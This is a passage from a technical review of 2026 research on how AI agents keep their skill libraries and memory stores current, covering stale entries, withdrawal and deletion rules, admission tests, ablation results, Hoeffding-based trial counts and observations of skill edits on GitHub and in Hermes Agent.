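1. The system replays checks that it saved from earlier successful runs. This takes no additional model calls.
2. If the results differ from before, it works out whether the difference conflicts with anything in the skill.
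3. It repairs only the affected content and tests the repair.
4. If a local repair isn't enough, it rebuilds the skill.

In the export example, a saved check might compare the number of exported rows with the total on the supplier's site. After the update, it would find 50 rows instead of 120. The system would then correct the option and leave the instructions for choosing a month unchanged. A new logo would also change the site but wouldn't conflict with the skill.

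Selective maintenance raised accuracy by up to 67 percentage points and reduced the number of steps by up to 37%, compared with continuing to use the stale skill. These are best cases, and the comparison doesn't show how much better a repaired skill is than no skill.

### Updating skills after a software release

Developers often publish exactly what changed in a new version, so an agent could use that record to update its skills. Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Repo2Skill-Evo* on 105 releases of 57 software projects, mostly in AI. An agent can still find and load an outdated skill, and nothing marks it as outdated, a problem they call "silent staleness".

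For each release, two models wrote skills from the old version of the project's code. An expert chose the better set, corrected it and checked it against that code. The researchers then identified every line of the skills that the official record of code changes showed to be wrong. They found 12,217 of these stale lines, with a median of 92 per release. An agent received the skills and the record of changes, and had to correct or remove the stale lines without changing the rest.

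The researchers measured recall, the share of stale lines that the agent changed, and precision, the share of changed lines that were stale. F1 combines the two. If an agent changes 100 lines, including 70 of the 92 stale ones, its recall is 76%, its precision is 70% and its F1 is 73%. The table shows averages over three runs per release.

| Model | F1 | Precision | Affected skill files found |
|---|---|---|---|
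| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.7% | 75.7% | 95% |
| GLM-5.1 | 64.3% | 72.4% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8% | 55.7% | 93% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.0% | 71.6% | 74% |
| Doubao Seed 2 Pro | 39.8% | 73.3% | 53% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 29.9% | 74.9% | 51% |

The weaker models mostly changed too little. MiniMax corrected or removed only 22.6% of the stale lines, partly because it never reached many of the files that contained them. GPT-5.4 had the highest recall, 74.6%, but on average it changed almost three times as many lines as were stale. On 20 of the hardest releases, telling the agents which files to edit raised the average F1 from 32.8% to 45.0%, so finding the right file was only part of the difficulty.

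The F1 score may understate GPT-5.4's performance, because it counts a harmless rewording of a valid line as an error. It also gives full credit for replacing a stale line with another wrong one. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the finished skills instead, both ranked GPT-5.4 second, ahead of GLM-5.1. But both judges were also among the models tested.

Duan and colleagues did not have agents use the updated skills, so it isn't clear how much the remaining errors would matter. They also chose only releases that had this effect, so the test doesn't show how often releases make skills stale.

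An owner who can't keep such skills current could have the agent read the project's code instead. In a small test on ten of the projects, GPT-5.4 scored 8.68 out of 10 with up-to-date skills, 8.64 with the source code and 5.88 with neither. Reading the code took about five times as many tokens as using the skills.

### Changes that nobody announces

In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications. They made 26 changes during the tests and left the agents to discover them. A limited budget for searches and other actions stopped agents from rediscovering everything before each task.

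After the first task affected by a change, no model had recorded more than 37.6% of the necessary updates. An agent can complete that task and still leave its notes wrong, so checking only whether the task was completed would miss the mistake. For example, the agent may find that a folder of delivery documents has moved and finish the delivery, but leave the old location in its notes. Or it may correct the location but delete delivery rules that are still valid.

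GPT-6.1 Sol had recorded only 24.7% of the updates after the first affected task, but it recorded many of the others later. It scored 64.6 out of 100 for how soon its notes became fully correct, where 100 means they were correct right after that first task and 0 means they were still not fully correct by the next change or the end of the tasks.

The stores were still very useful overall. GPT-6.1 Sol's average task score was 74.0 with its store and 24.8 when the researchers cleared the store after every task. On the tasks where a change first took effect, it scored 39.1 with its store. The first two averages include tasks before any change, so they don't show whether the store helped or harmed the agent right after a change.

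### When an old entry contradicts a new one

Adding a correct entry doesn't remove the wrong one. Suppose an agent notes in March that a customer wants invoices by post, and in June that the customer wants them by email. Both notes are relevant to a question about sending invoices, so a search by meaning may return both, or only the older one.

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a long series of tasks in which the correct tool changed partway through without notice. It compared several ways of maintaining a store, with 50 repetitions. The table shows the share of tasks completed after the change.

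| Type of store | Success |
|---|---|
| No store | 0.309 |
| Adds new entries and keeps the old ones | 0.210 |
| Replaces an entry after a different tool succeeds | 0.210 |
| Clears the store after it detects failure | 0.796 |
| Withdraws the contradicted entry | 0.950 |

The replacement rule did no better than keeping everything because it replaced an old entry only after a success with the new tool. Until then, the old entry stayed active and directed the agent to the wrong tool. Withdrawal requires only evidence that the old entry has stopped working, after which the agent no longer sees it and is free to try something else.

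TEPA files entries by the question they answer, such as which tool to use for a certain type of file. It counts how often later evidence supports or contradicts each entry, and estimates whether the entry is still valid:

```
estimate = (supporting + 1) / (supporting + contradicting + 2)
```

TEPA withdraws an entry if the estimate drops below 0.3 after at least five observations. Under this rule alone, an entry with 20 supporting observations would need 49 contradicting ones before it was withdrawn. TEPA therefore also withdraws an entry if it has at least three recent results and their success rate is below 0.34. Withdrawn entries go into an archive, and the system can restore them if the old tool becomes correct again. Most of TEPA's remaining errors came in the first few tasks after the change, before it had enough evidence to act.

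Zhou and colleagues also give a condition, ξη > b, under which keeping every entry is worse than having no store. Here ξ is the chance that the agent sees a stale entry, η is the chance that it follows an entry it sees, and b is the benefit from entries that are still correct. For example, if an agent sees a stale entry on 80% of tasks and follows it half the time, it loses 40 percentage points, which the correct entries would have to make up.

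However, the simulated agent was a program with fixed rules, not a language model. The score of 0.210 shows what can happen when an agent trusts a stale entry, but not how often a language model would trust one.

In another test, a language model answered questions about facts that later facts had replaced. It scored 0.583 with a store that kept everything and 0.890 with either withdrawal or simple replacement. When someone states the new fact outright, overwriting the old one is enough. Withdrawal is better than replacement mainly when the agent has to discover the new answer by trial and error.

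Withdrawing entries can also remove the harm without making the store useful. In a simulation of changing user preferences, a store that kept everything scored 0.138 after the preferences reversed, compared with 0.837 for no store. A version of TEPA that also tested new entries before using them scored 0.872. Across all tasks, though, its score differed from the score with no store by only 0.002.

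The method also depends on recognizing that two entries answer the same question. This is fairly easy when both record a customer's delivery preference, but much harder when both are loosely worded lessons about checking exports.

### Signs that an entry is out of date

An owner who can't retest every entry after every change to the environment needs some sign of which ones to check. Each of the common signs misses some stale entries and flags some good ones.

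| Sign | What it misses | What it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|
| Age | A recent entry that a change has just made wrong | Old entries that still work |
| Failure counts | Wrong results that look like successes, and entries too rarely used to fail often | Good entries used on hard tasks |
| Replayed checks | Changes in anything the checks don't cover | Good entries, when a site is temporarily down |
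| Release notes | Unannounced changes | Valid instructions about a feature that changed in some other way |
| Stated preconditions | Assumptions that nobody wrote down | Entries with conditions that are too strict |

An entry becomes wrong when its subject changes, which may be a day or ten years after the agent wrote it. Age is therefore a poor guide to whether an entry is still correct, though it is easy to check and some products archive entries by it. In the tool simulation by Zhou and colleagues, favoring recent entries scored about 0.210 after the change, no better than keeping everything.

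Failure counts are useful only if someone notices the failures. An agent that exports only 50 of 120 invoices may record a success. Old failures can also count against an entry that someone has since repaired. *OpenKAGE* (2026) describes a system that keeps two records for each skill, one of whether the latest fix worked and one of whether the skill is reliable overall.

Counts of successes, by contrast, can overstate how much an entry helps, because the agent may have succeeded without it. In *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026) ran 240 tasks both with and without a relevant skill. The agent succeeded on 227 tasks with the skill, but only 23 of those successes depended on it, since the agent also completed the other 204 tasks without it. The skill did harm in 7 tasks. A stale skill could have a similarly high count of successes if the agent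 works around it.

Repeating checks after an entry joins the library can catch errors that no one has reported. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), the robot-learning system ASPIRE checks an entry only when it first joins, and its developers acknowledge that entries may later become stale. Replaying a whole task would cover more than replaying a few checks, but it's safe only for tasks that can be repeated without harm, such as exports, which rules out tasks like payments.

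Release notes help only with products that publish them, and someone still has to work out which entries a change affects. A simple scanner for new software versions is a poor substitute. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested such a scanner in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*. It found only 11% of the changes that had made skills stale, and raised false alarms in 10% of cases where nothing important had changed.

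### Writing down what a skill depends on

Fan and colleagues built SkillGuard, which turns a skill's assumptions about its environment into a list of conditions to check. A model first decides whether the skill depends on each web address, version number or setting in its text. For example, the version number matters if the skill installs version 2 of a program, but not if a comment merely mentions that the author once used version 2.

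This step reduced false alarms. A system that checked every address and version number raised false alarms in 40% of cases and found 30% of the harmful changes. SkillGuard raised none in 599 cases where the skill still worked, even though the text or some values had changed in 550 of them. It found between 24% and 76% of the harmful changes, depending on which of five models it used.

In that test, SkillGuard received a list of what had changed and had to match it to the skills. It found less when it had to discover changes through sources such as software registries and live web addresses. Of 49 real skills, 22 were stale according to labels the researchers had set in advance, and SkillGuard flagged 12 of these. It also flagged two skills labeled as current, but the researchers later concluded that both were stale.

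Knowing which condition has failed also makes repair easier. A model told only that a skill was stale fixed 10% of the skills in one attempt. It fixed 60% when given a plain description of the change and 78% when given SkillGuard's record of the failed condition, though the gap between those two could be due to chance. The repairs replaced one value with another, such as an old web address with a new one. SkillGuard could not repair any of the three skills that needed a new way of logging in.

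A condition about names and versions would not catch the renamed export option, because `--all` still exists. The skill would also need to check the result, for instance that the number of exported rows matches the total on the site. *ContractSkill* (Lu, Zuo et al., 2026) describes web skills that include such conditions. Each skill lists what must be true before it starts, what the agent should see after each step and what must be true at the end. If a check fails, the system identifies the step and the type of error, such as a missing button or an unexpected result. It then tries a small edit to that part and keeps the edit only if the skill scores better on a measure that rewards success and penalizes extra cost and unnecessary changes. Lu and colleagues developed this mainly to fix skills that were faulty when a model first wrote them, so their experiments do not directly test the repair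 of stale skills.

Checks on whether advice applies can also stop an agent from using advice that would have worked. *CRAFT* (2026) describes experiments in which a simulated robot arm had to empty a container and could reuse earlier solutions when an object slipped from its grip. After conditions changed, it succeeded in 0 of 16 attempts with its old memory and in all 16 with an updated one. In a separate comparison over 48 situations, the robot succeeded in 41 with a simple memory but in only 32 with learned checks on whether an earlier solution applied, because the checks held back useful solutions.

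## Trials of admission, merging and deletion rules

Randomized tests take many runs, so most systems that manage their own stores rely on fixed rules. An admission rule is a test that a new entry must pass before it joins the store. Other rules merge near-copies and rewrite or delete weak entries. According to Li's survey, admission and repair repeatedly prove important.

Comparing whole systems doesn't show which rule helped, because the systems differ in many other ways. EvoSkill, for example, keeps the versions of its library that score best on tasks set aside for testing. *SkillBrew* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found that it solved 37.3% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 47.0% for Voyager, which never deletes a skill. But *SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that EvoSkill beat the researchers' own system on questions about US Treasury documents, 75.4% to 73.1%. A clearer test,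 called an ablation, is to switch off one rule and run the system again with everything else unchanged.

### Testing a change before accepting it

SELM manages a library of up to 30 skills. After each batch of practice tasks, a model proposes additions, edits and deletions. SELM then tests the changed library on a separate set of tasks and keeps the changes only if the score rises.

On spreadsheet tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the full SELM system scored 56.5%. Without the admission test it scored 42.5%, slightly below the 44.3% for Claude with no skills. The other parts of SELM therefore brought no benefit without the admission test to filter changes. This ablation covers only one model and one type of task, but the 14-point drop is large.

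SELM also keeps a list of retired skills and bars them from returning. Without this list, the score fell to 50.4%. The list blocks skills only by name, so the same bad advice could return under a different name.

An admission test is unreliable when it uses few tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds about half the time, and its owner tries the old and new versions of a store once on each of 40 tasks. A change that lowers the true success rate by five percentage points will still score higher by chance almost 30% of the time, and one that raises it by five points will fail to score higher 37% of the time. With 400 tasks, each error happens less than 10% of the time.

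*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured such mistakes in agents that trade in a simulated market. After each practice episode, an agent proposed new versions of its skills. The researchers tested every version, including those the agent rejected, on hidden episodes, and compared a lenient admission rule with a stricter one.

| | Lenient rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
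| Agreement between the admission test and the hidden test | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Accepted changes that improved hidden results | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Decisions that let in a harmful change | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Decisions that missed an improvement | 0.0% | 16.5% |

The stricter rule halved the number of harmful changes, but mainly because it accepted fewer changes overall. It was no better at predicting which changes would help. Agents using it still did better on the hidden episodes, so in this market the benefit of avoiding harmful changes outweighed the loss of helpful ones.

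When agents proposed four versions instead of one, they did somewhat better in conditions like those they had practiced in, but much worse when the conditions changed. With more versions to choose from, there is a greater chance that one scores well by luck or fits the practice episodes too closely.

### Merging, promoting or deleting lessons

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three rules for pruning or reorganizing a library within the same agent. The agent attempted one research task 50 or 100 times, received a score after each attempt and wrote down lessons for the next. The tasks were 10 machine-learning competitions and 50 problems that required faster code for graphics chips. The agent ran on three models. The baseline version kept every lesson.

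| Rule | Average gain over keeping everything | Range across six combinations of model and task type |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a lesson after five attempts in a row that don't use it | 4.1% | 1.0–6.8% |
| Promote a lesson to a permanent instruction if it was in use during an improvement | 3.0% | 1.0–6.0% |
| Merge a new lesson with an old one if their embeddings are at least 0.8 similar | 2.2% | 0.7–4.5% |

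All three rules helped in every combination, but the differences between them are small, and the results table gives no margins of error. Keeping every lesson was also 2.1% better than writing none, and deleting unused lessons was better still. In the competitions, an agent running on gpt-oss-120b ended with 312 lessons if it kept everything and 31 if it deleted unused ones.

Tam and colleagues found that merging sometimes weakened the conditions under which a lesson applied. Promotion could keep a lesson in the prompt after the agent had changed its solution and no longer needed the advice. Deletion avoids both problems because it doesn't change the wording of lessons and is based on what the agent currently uses.

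However, the deletion rule suits this unusual setting better than most. The agent starts each task with an empty library, so a lesson it has ignored five times is probably out of date. An agent that does varied office work might not need its invoice skill for hundreds of tasks, and the same rule would delete that skill within a day.

How much the rule deletes also depends on how many lessons the model picks. GPT-6 Sol picked 0.5 to 0.6 lessons per attempt, or about three every five attempts, so its library could hold only about three lessons besides those written in the last five attempts. The gpt-oss-120b model picked about seven per attempt, so it could keep up to 35.

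Keeping a short, separate summary of every attempt improved results by 8.6%, more than any of these rules did. A single running summary improved them by only 0.3%, which fits the earlier evidence that repeated rewriting loses detail.

### Why usefulness alone is a poor guide to near-copies

SkillBrew measures a skill's usefulness by repeating a task without it. The agent normally receives three skills. If it succeeds with all three but fails without one of them, SkillBrew credits that skill with the success.

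This test can undervalue skills that are near-copies of each other. Suppose two of the three skills contain the same good advice. Withholding either one changes nothing because the agent still has the other, so both seem useless, and an owner who deletes both loses the advice.

SkillBrew therefore also scores the library as a whole. One score is for diversity and falls when skills have similar embeddings. For a library of two skills with similarity r, it is approximately:

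```
diversity = √(1 − r²)
```

Two unrelated skills score 1, and two with a similarity of 0.9 score 0.44. Another score, coverage, rises when the agent finds skills for more of its tasks and uses more of the library.

With Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, choosing libraries by usefulness alone gave a success rate of 45.8%. Adding diversity raised it to 51.4%, adding coverage instead raised it to 52.6%, and using all three scores raised it to 59.0%. This is good evidence that a rule should depend on how skills overlap as well as how each one performs.

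### Rewriting or removing weak skills

Hu and colleagues also tested which kinds of edit their system, SkillBrew, needs. A model could add skills in every version, and in some it could also rewrite or remove them.

| Allowed edits | ALFWorld tasks completed | WebShop tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No skills at all | 31.2% | 19.5% |
| Add | 47.0% | 26.4% |
| Add and remove | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| Add and rewrite | 53.5% | 37.6% |
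| Add, rewrite and remove | 59.0% | 38.4% |

Rewriting helped more than removal on both sets of tasks. According to the researchers, this is because most of the weak skills were partly right, so a small edit could fix them, while removal also discarded the good part. This is compatible with the experiments in which rewriting damaged notes, because SkillBrew tries several edited libraries on separate tasks and can keep the old one if none is better.

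The results in the row for adding alone are the same as Voyager's in the main comparison, including on a third measure, the average WebShop score. The researchers may have reused Voyager's results instead of running SkillBrew with the other edits switched off. If so, the gap between that row and the others could reflect other differences between the two systems.

### A benefit that didn't depend on the damage

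*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) reports a large benefit from routine maintenance. The system merges duplicates, retires rarely useful skills, repairs broken ones, and adds missing checks and format converters. On ALFWorld it scored 79.5% with maintenance and 71.9% without. It also scored 71.9% with only merging switched off, and 73.2% with only retirement switched off.

Maintenance seems unlikely to have produced these differences. The library in this test held 200 expert-selected skills with no duplicates or deliberately damaged entries, so there should have been little to merge or retire. The skills also came from SkillsBench's professional tasks, which have little to do with ALFWorld's household chores.

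The researchers repeated the ablation with 1,000 skills, half of which were deliberately damaged copies. The score was 80.0% with maintenance and 72.4% without, the same 7.6-point difference as before. Maintenance should have mattered much more with so many damaged skills, so something other than cleaning up bad skills probably caused most of the difference.

Song and colleagues also gave the maintained 200-skill library to seven other agents, whose scores rose by 0 to 2.9 points. This is a better estimate of what maintenance itself adds, although this library needed little maintenance. All these scores measure whether an agent's plan exactly matched a prepared list of actions, so a different but workable plan would fail.

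### How Ratchet manages a library

In *Library Drift*, Zhang and colleagues define library drift as unchecked growth of a skill library that eventually makes an agent less successful than it would be with no skills. Their remedy is a system called Ratchet.

They tested it on short Python problems. Claude Opus 4.7 solved most of the original 378 problems in all five of its trial attempts, so the researchers drew 100 from the rest. Ratchet learned from 60 of these and used the other 40 only for testing. In each of 100 rounds, it worked through all the problems as follows:

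1. A search finds skills that may suit the problem. A model picks one of them or decides to use none.
2. Claude writes a program in one attempt, without being able to run it, and automatic tests mark it right or wrong.
3. A second model call examines failures, names the kind of mistake and judges whether the skill helped or hurt.
4. When at least three failures show the same kind of mistake, a model writes a skill to prevent it. It follows a written guide on how to write skills, and can add at most two per round.
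5. Ratchet updates every skill's score and removes the weakest skills.

The score is:

```
score = (successes − failures) / trials
```

Ratchet retires a skill if its score is −0.10 or lower after at least 100 trials. At exactly 100 trials, this means 45 successes or fewer. Ratchet limits the library to 50 active skills and removes the one with the lowest score when a new skill would exceed that limit.

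With this score, Ratchet can retire helpful skills and keep harmful ones, because the score doesn't account for how often the agent would succeed without them. Claude initially solved about 26% of the test problems, and Ratchet would retire a skill that raised its success rate on such problems to 44%. It would also keep a skill that lowered the success rate on easier problems from 80% to 60%. Minton's formula avoids this mistake because it counts what a rule saves compared with not having it.

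### Eight ablations

Zhang and colleagues ran the full system and eight altered versions three times each. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the success rate on the test problems between the first ten rounds and the last ten.

| Version | Change | Active skills at the end | Test problems given a skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | +32.8 | 50 | 73% |
| 1. Writes skills but never uses them | +0.2 | 42 | 0% |
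| 2. Always uses the closest match | +7.7 | 42 | 98% |
| 3. No guide to writing skills | +18.7 | 50 | 80% |
| 4. Hasty retirement | −1.9 | 2 | 19% |
| 5. Doesn't combine similar names for mistakes | +37.4 | 50 | 80% |
| 6. Doesn't check whether a skill already covers a mistake | +36.3 | 50 | 70% |
| 7. Cap of 100 skills | +31.7 | 100 | 75% |
| 8. Updates the writing guide every ten rounds | +37.2 | 50 | 74% |

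The full system more than doubled Claude's success rate, to 58.4% in the last ten rounds. Skills that agents write for themselves can therefore help considerably, at least when the agent repeatedly works on the same kind of problem.

The results suggest that the most valuable part is the model that decides whether to use a skill, although the researchers say it is the writing guide. Removing the guide lowered the score by 14 points, while removing the option to use no skill lowered it by 25. This fits the LASSY experiments, in which restricting the use of lemmas also worked best.

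Versions 5 and 6 each lack one check against duplicates, and both did slightly better than the full system. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such checks are unnecessary if a good guide keeps the skills consistent. However, they switched off only one check at a time, and the system has a third, which compares the text of the skills themselves. The results therefore don't show what would happen with all three off.

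The average gain was about the same when the cap was doubled, but the results varied more between runs. With a cap of 100, the gains in the three runs were 17, 34 and 44 points, compared with 30 to 34 points with a cap of 50. Three runs are too few to establish that the larger cap caused the extra variation.

Version 4 retired a skill after only 20 trials if it had no more successes than failures. This left only two active skills, and the success rate ended 1.9 points below its level in the first ten rounds. That decline is less than one of the 40 test problems and, with three runs, could be due to chance, so it doesn't prove Zhang and colleagues' claim that hasty retirement does active harm. It is clearer that hasty retirement lost the entire gain of 33 points. Version 4 changed both the number of trials and the required score, so the ablation can't show which change mattered more.

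None of the eight versions lets the library grow without limit. Version 1 never shows its skills to Claude, version 7 still has a cap, and the only version to end below its starting level had deleted almost everything. The experiment therefore doesn't directly demonstrate library drift, the failure it is meant to explain.

The experiments by Tam and colleagues come closer to the missing test. The agent that kept every lesson accumulated hundreds of them and still did slightly better on average than an agent with no stored lessons, although unchecked growth reduced the benefit.

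### How many trials are enough?

Even a useful skill will sometimes have a run of bad luck, so a deletion rule needs enough trials to tell the two apart. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit on how often an average is far from its true value. If each trial counts as +1 or −1 and the trials are independent, then after n trials:

```
chance of an error of at least ε  ≤  2 × exp(−n × ε² / 2)
```

With 100 trials, the inequality allows up to a 2 × exp(−2), or about 27%, chance that a skill's score is wrong by 0.20 or more. An error of 0.20 in the score is the difference between 50 and 60 successes in 100 trials.

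Zhang and colleagues use the inequality to argue that Ratchet can't do unlimited harm. By their formula, the success rate can't fall below the no-skill rate by more than:

```
τ + ε + C × δ  =  0.10 + 0.20 + 50 × 0.001  =  0.35
```

Here τ is the retirement threshold, ε is the possible error in a score, C is the maximum number of skills and δ is the chance that a given score has an error larger than ε. Claude's success rate without skills was 0.258, and the guaranteed minimum is 0.35 lower. That is below zero, so even by the researchers' own figures the guarantee doesn't rule out any success rate.

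Their figures are also inconsistent. After 100 trials, an error of 0.20 corresponds to a δ of 0.27, not 0.001. With 50 skills, the possible loss is 0.10 + 0.20 + 50 × 0.27, or 13.8, although a success rate can never fall by more than 1. If δ is 0.001, the error has to be 0.39 and the possible loss is 0.54, which is also more than Claude's success rate could have fallen.

More trials would not fully fix the argument, because the formula treats the score as the difference between success with and without the skill, but the score does not measure success without it. The harmful skill described above, which lowers success from 80% to 60%, scores +0.20 however often the agent uses it.

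The inequality can still show how much evidence an accurate score requires. Solving it for the number of trials gives:

```
n = 2 × ln(2/δ) / ε²
```

For an error of no more than 0.10 with 99% confidence, δ is 0.01 and n is 2 × ln(200) / 0.01, or about 1,060 trials per skill. To have the same confidence in all 50 scores at once, each skill would need about 1,840 trials. Ratchet made 10,000 attempts per run and used a skill in about 73% of its test attempts. If it used skills as often during practice, it had about 7,300 trials per run, enough to give 1,060 each to only about seven skills.

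Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound because it has to hold for any pattern of results. For a skill that succeeds about half the time, the actual chance of an error of 0.20 or more after 100 trials is about 5%, and about 660 trials are enough to keep the error within 0.10 with 99% confidence.

A limit of 100 trials is therefore reasonable for spotting very low success rates, and much safer than 20. If Ratchet checked a skill that succeeds 60% of the time just once, after 100 trials, it would wrongly retire the skill about 0.2% of the time. Under the hasty rule, a single check after 20 trials would retire it 24% of the time. Since Ratchet checks after every round, the real chances of wrongly retiring the skill are higher in both cases.

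### Deleting only on strong evidence

In *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe a rule that corrects both weaknesses of Ratchet's score. Their system, TrackRL, has an agent attempt the same task several times and randomly chooses which of the selected skills each attempt receives. It then compares attempts with and without each skill, as in the randomized tests of lesson blocks.

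TrackRL removes a skill as harmful only if:

```
estimated effect + λ × standard error < 0
```

λ sets how many standard errors TrackRL adds to a skill's estimated effect to get the optimistic estimate. Suppose λ is 2 and a skill seems to lower the success rate by 11 points. If the standard error is 5 points, TrackRL removes the skill, because the optimistic estimate is still a loss of 1 point. If the standard error is 6 points, the skill stays until there is more evidence. TrackRL doesn't remove new skills until they have been through a minimum number of comparisons. It also has a size limit, but exceeds it if the only skills left to remove are useful or still untested.

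On ALFWorld, the agent succeeded on 78.1% of tasks with the full TrackRL system and 71.9% when TrackRL never removed a skill. When TrackRL could not estimate each skill's effect separately, the rate fell to 61.7%. These estimates probably mattered more than deletion because TrackRL also uses them to choose which skills to give the agent.

These figures don't transfer directly to an agent with fixed weights, because TrackRL trains the model at the same time and may remove a skill because the model has learned to manage without it. But the deletion rule doesn't require training, and the results suggest that it would rarely find clear harm. As evidence accumulated, most estimated effects moved close to zero. TrackRL removed few skills as harmful, and most removals were due to the size limit.

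### What the rules cost

Any rule based on recent use or average results can remove an entry that is rarely needed but hard to replace. Ratchet's cap is particularly risky because, as described, it can remove a skill before it has had 100 trials. A new skill that fails once has the lowest possible score and could be the next to go. In an average run, 89 skills left the active library, but the estimated 7,300 trials were enough to give 100 each to at most 73, so some skills must have left with fewer than the 100 trials that the retirement rule requires. SkillBrew's coverage score also favors libraries without rarely used skills.

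SkillOps protects against such losses by retiring a rarely useful skill only if the library contains a duplicate, much as Smyth and Keane's footprint deletion started by removing cases that others could replace. But SkillOps only counts skills as duplicates if their text is identical, so it misses those that give the same advice in different words.

Better judgments usually require more model calls. Ratchet made about 4,300 calls per run to examine failures, on top of 10,000 to solve problems, and took 6.5 hours, compared with 2.3 hours for the version that never used its skills. Regularly updating the writing guide increased the time to 10.1 hours. SkillBrew may have to repeat a task three times to judge three skills, although it can reuse more than 60% of these results after the first round.

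In the simulated market, the most successful method used 121 million tokens, compared with 34 million for an agent that learned nothing. Only 22 million of the extra tokens went into writing and revising skills, and the rest went into running tasks, including trial runs of new versions. The deletion rule used by Tam and colleagues takes far less computation because it only has to count which lessons the agent uses. SkillOps also relies mostly on simple checks and needed nine model calls to maintain a library of 2,000 skills.

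Most of these rules, like randomized tests, need a reliable success signal, so they are hard to apply to work that no program can check. A rule that counts uses doesn't need one, but it would keep a popular entry even if that entry did harm, as LASSY's most frequently used lemmas probably did.

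## Observations of libraries in use

Evidence on stores outside controlled tests comes from edit histories, product documentation and logs of long runs. These records show what happens to entries over weeks or months, but they rarely show whether an agent would have done better if its store had been left alone or had not existed.

### Edit histories on GitHub

The largest record covers skills on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched 196,970 repositories (project folders) that were active between September 2025 and April 2026, and found 296,051 possible skill files. They kept those with more than three commits (saved changes) and removed duplicates and commits that only corrected spelling or spacing. This left 84,200 skills with 750,898 commits.

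Most skills changed little. More than a third of the skills collected had no recorded substantive change after their creation. Of the final 84,200, 58.5% had fewer than five changes and 4% had more than 20. These figures overstate how common maintenance is, because a skill needed at least four commits to enter the sample.

When changes did come, the gap between one and the next was a week or less in 83.1% of cases and more than a month in 6.0%. Huang and colleagues suggest that developers adjust a skill quickly after its first uses until it becomes stable. But an abandoned skill would produce the same pattern, because the time since its last edit doesn't count as a gap. Long gaps also had little chance to appear in a period of less than eight months.

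To find out what the changes did, the researchers had a language model label the edits to 5,628 of the more popular and frequently changed skills. Some of their categories can be grouped as follows:

| Kind of change | Share of changes |
|---|---|
| Matching the skill to changed tools, formats or other surroundings | 17.9% |
| Adding knowledge or extending the procedure | 15.1% |
| Simplifying the skill or removing duplicate and unnecessary material | 13.1% |
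| Reorganizing the skill | 2.4% |

Most of the other changes refined or modified existing text. The first row suggests that authors regularly update skills to keep them current, and the third row suggests that they often find skills too long. The table counts edits rather than words, so it doesn't show whether skills grew overall. The labels are also approximate, since they matched human labels for 82% of changes in a check that covered commits from only 27 skills.

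When changes were counted by purpose instead of type, 9.4% were meant to make a skill easier to find. This fits the experiments on routing, in which agents had to choose skills from short descriptions. In the full sample, 28.9% of skills lacked a statement of when to use them. Only 35.2% included a step for checking the result, so an agent using most of these skills would get no warning if an export returned 50 invoices instead of 120.

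An edit history alone doesn't show whether a skill has improved. Huang and colleagues used two programs that scan skills for risks to check 876 edits meant to make skills more secure. One scanner found fewer serious risks after 15.2% of the edits and more after 12.5%. The other found fewer after 10.8% and more after 7.3%. Scanners can miss real improvements, so these results don't prove that most of the edits failed.

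The study doesn't separate skills written by people from skills written by agents. The researchers call the editors developers, but a commit under a person's name may contain text that an agent wrote. The figures therefore describe skills in general, not libraries that agents write for themselves. They also track individual skills, so they don't show how fast whole libraries grew or how often people deleted a skill.

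### Hermes Agent's rules for unused skills

Hermes Agent, made by Nous Research, saves skills from its own work. According to Nous Research's *Curator*, a page of the product's documentation, a library without maintenance fills up with dozens of narrow near-duplicates. A maintenance program called the curator therefore runs about once a week, when the agent has been idle for at least two hours. By default, it follows these rules:

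- It marks a skill as "stale" after 14 days without use. The label refers only to disuse, and the skill may still be correct.
- It moves a skill to an archive after 30 days without use. The owner can restore it, and the curator never deletes anything automatically.
- It skips skills that the owner has pinned and skills that a scheduled job needs, even if the job is paused.
- It doesn't merge skills unless the owner turns this on, because merging uses extra tokens and makes broad changes to the library.

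Further down, the same page gives the limits as 30 and 90 days, which appear to be outdated.

Leaving merging off is a sensible default, given how much detail models lost in the rewriting experiments. If the owner turns it on, Hermes Agent first saves a copy of the active library. It also logs every change to a skill, so the owner can undo a single edit. But it normally keeps only two copies, and it drops the oldest log entries once the log exceeds five megabytes. An owner who discovers a lost detail months later may not be able to recover it.

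Pinning a skill only prevents the agent from archiving or deleting it. A separate background review, which runs about every ten turns of a conversation, can still rewrite any skill, including pinned and handwritten ones. To prevent unwanted rewrites, an owner has to turn on a setting that requires approval for each one.

The curator may also not manage most of the library, because it covers only skills that the background review created or that the owner has handed over. In a sample report in the documentation, it manages 43 skills and excludes 112, most of which the agent had written during conversations. Those 112 stay in the library however long they go unused.

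Disuse is a weak sign that a skill is useless, because an agent may need the skill only rarely or, as in the routing experiments, fail to open it when it would help. Restoring an archived skill is easy, but someone first has to notice that it is missing.

The curator can't use its records to correct such mistakes. Hermes Agent counts how often it views, loads and edits each skill, but these counts don't measure whether the task succeeded.

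### Reading limits and regular audits

Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines of its notes at the start of a session, though it can store more. It leaves out later lines even if the agent has used them recently.

The instruction files that people write for coding agents also become less effective as they grow. Osmani (2026), in *Audit your Agent files*, explains that people tend to add a rule every time the agent makes a mistake, and that the agent follows the longer file less reliably. Many files exceed the 200 lines that Anthropic recommends, and some have thousands. Osmani runs Claude Code's `/doctor` command every few weeks, reviews the agent's memory separately, and checks whether each instruction is still needed.

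These three approaches can go wrong in different ways:

| Approach | Basis for the decision | What happens to the text | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
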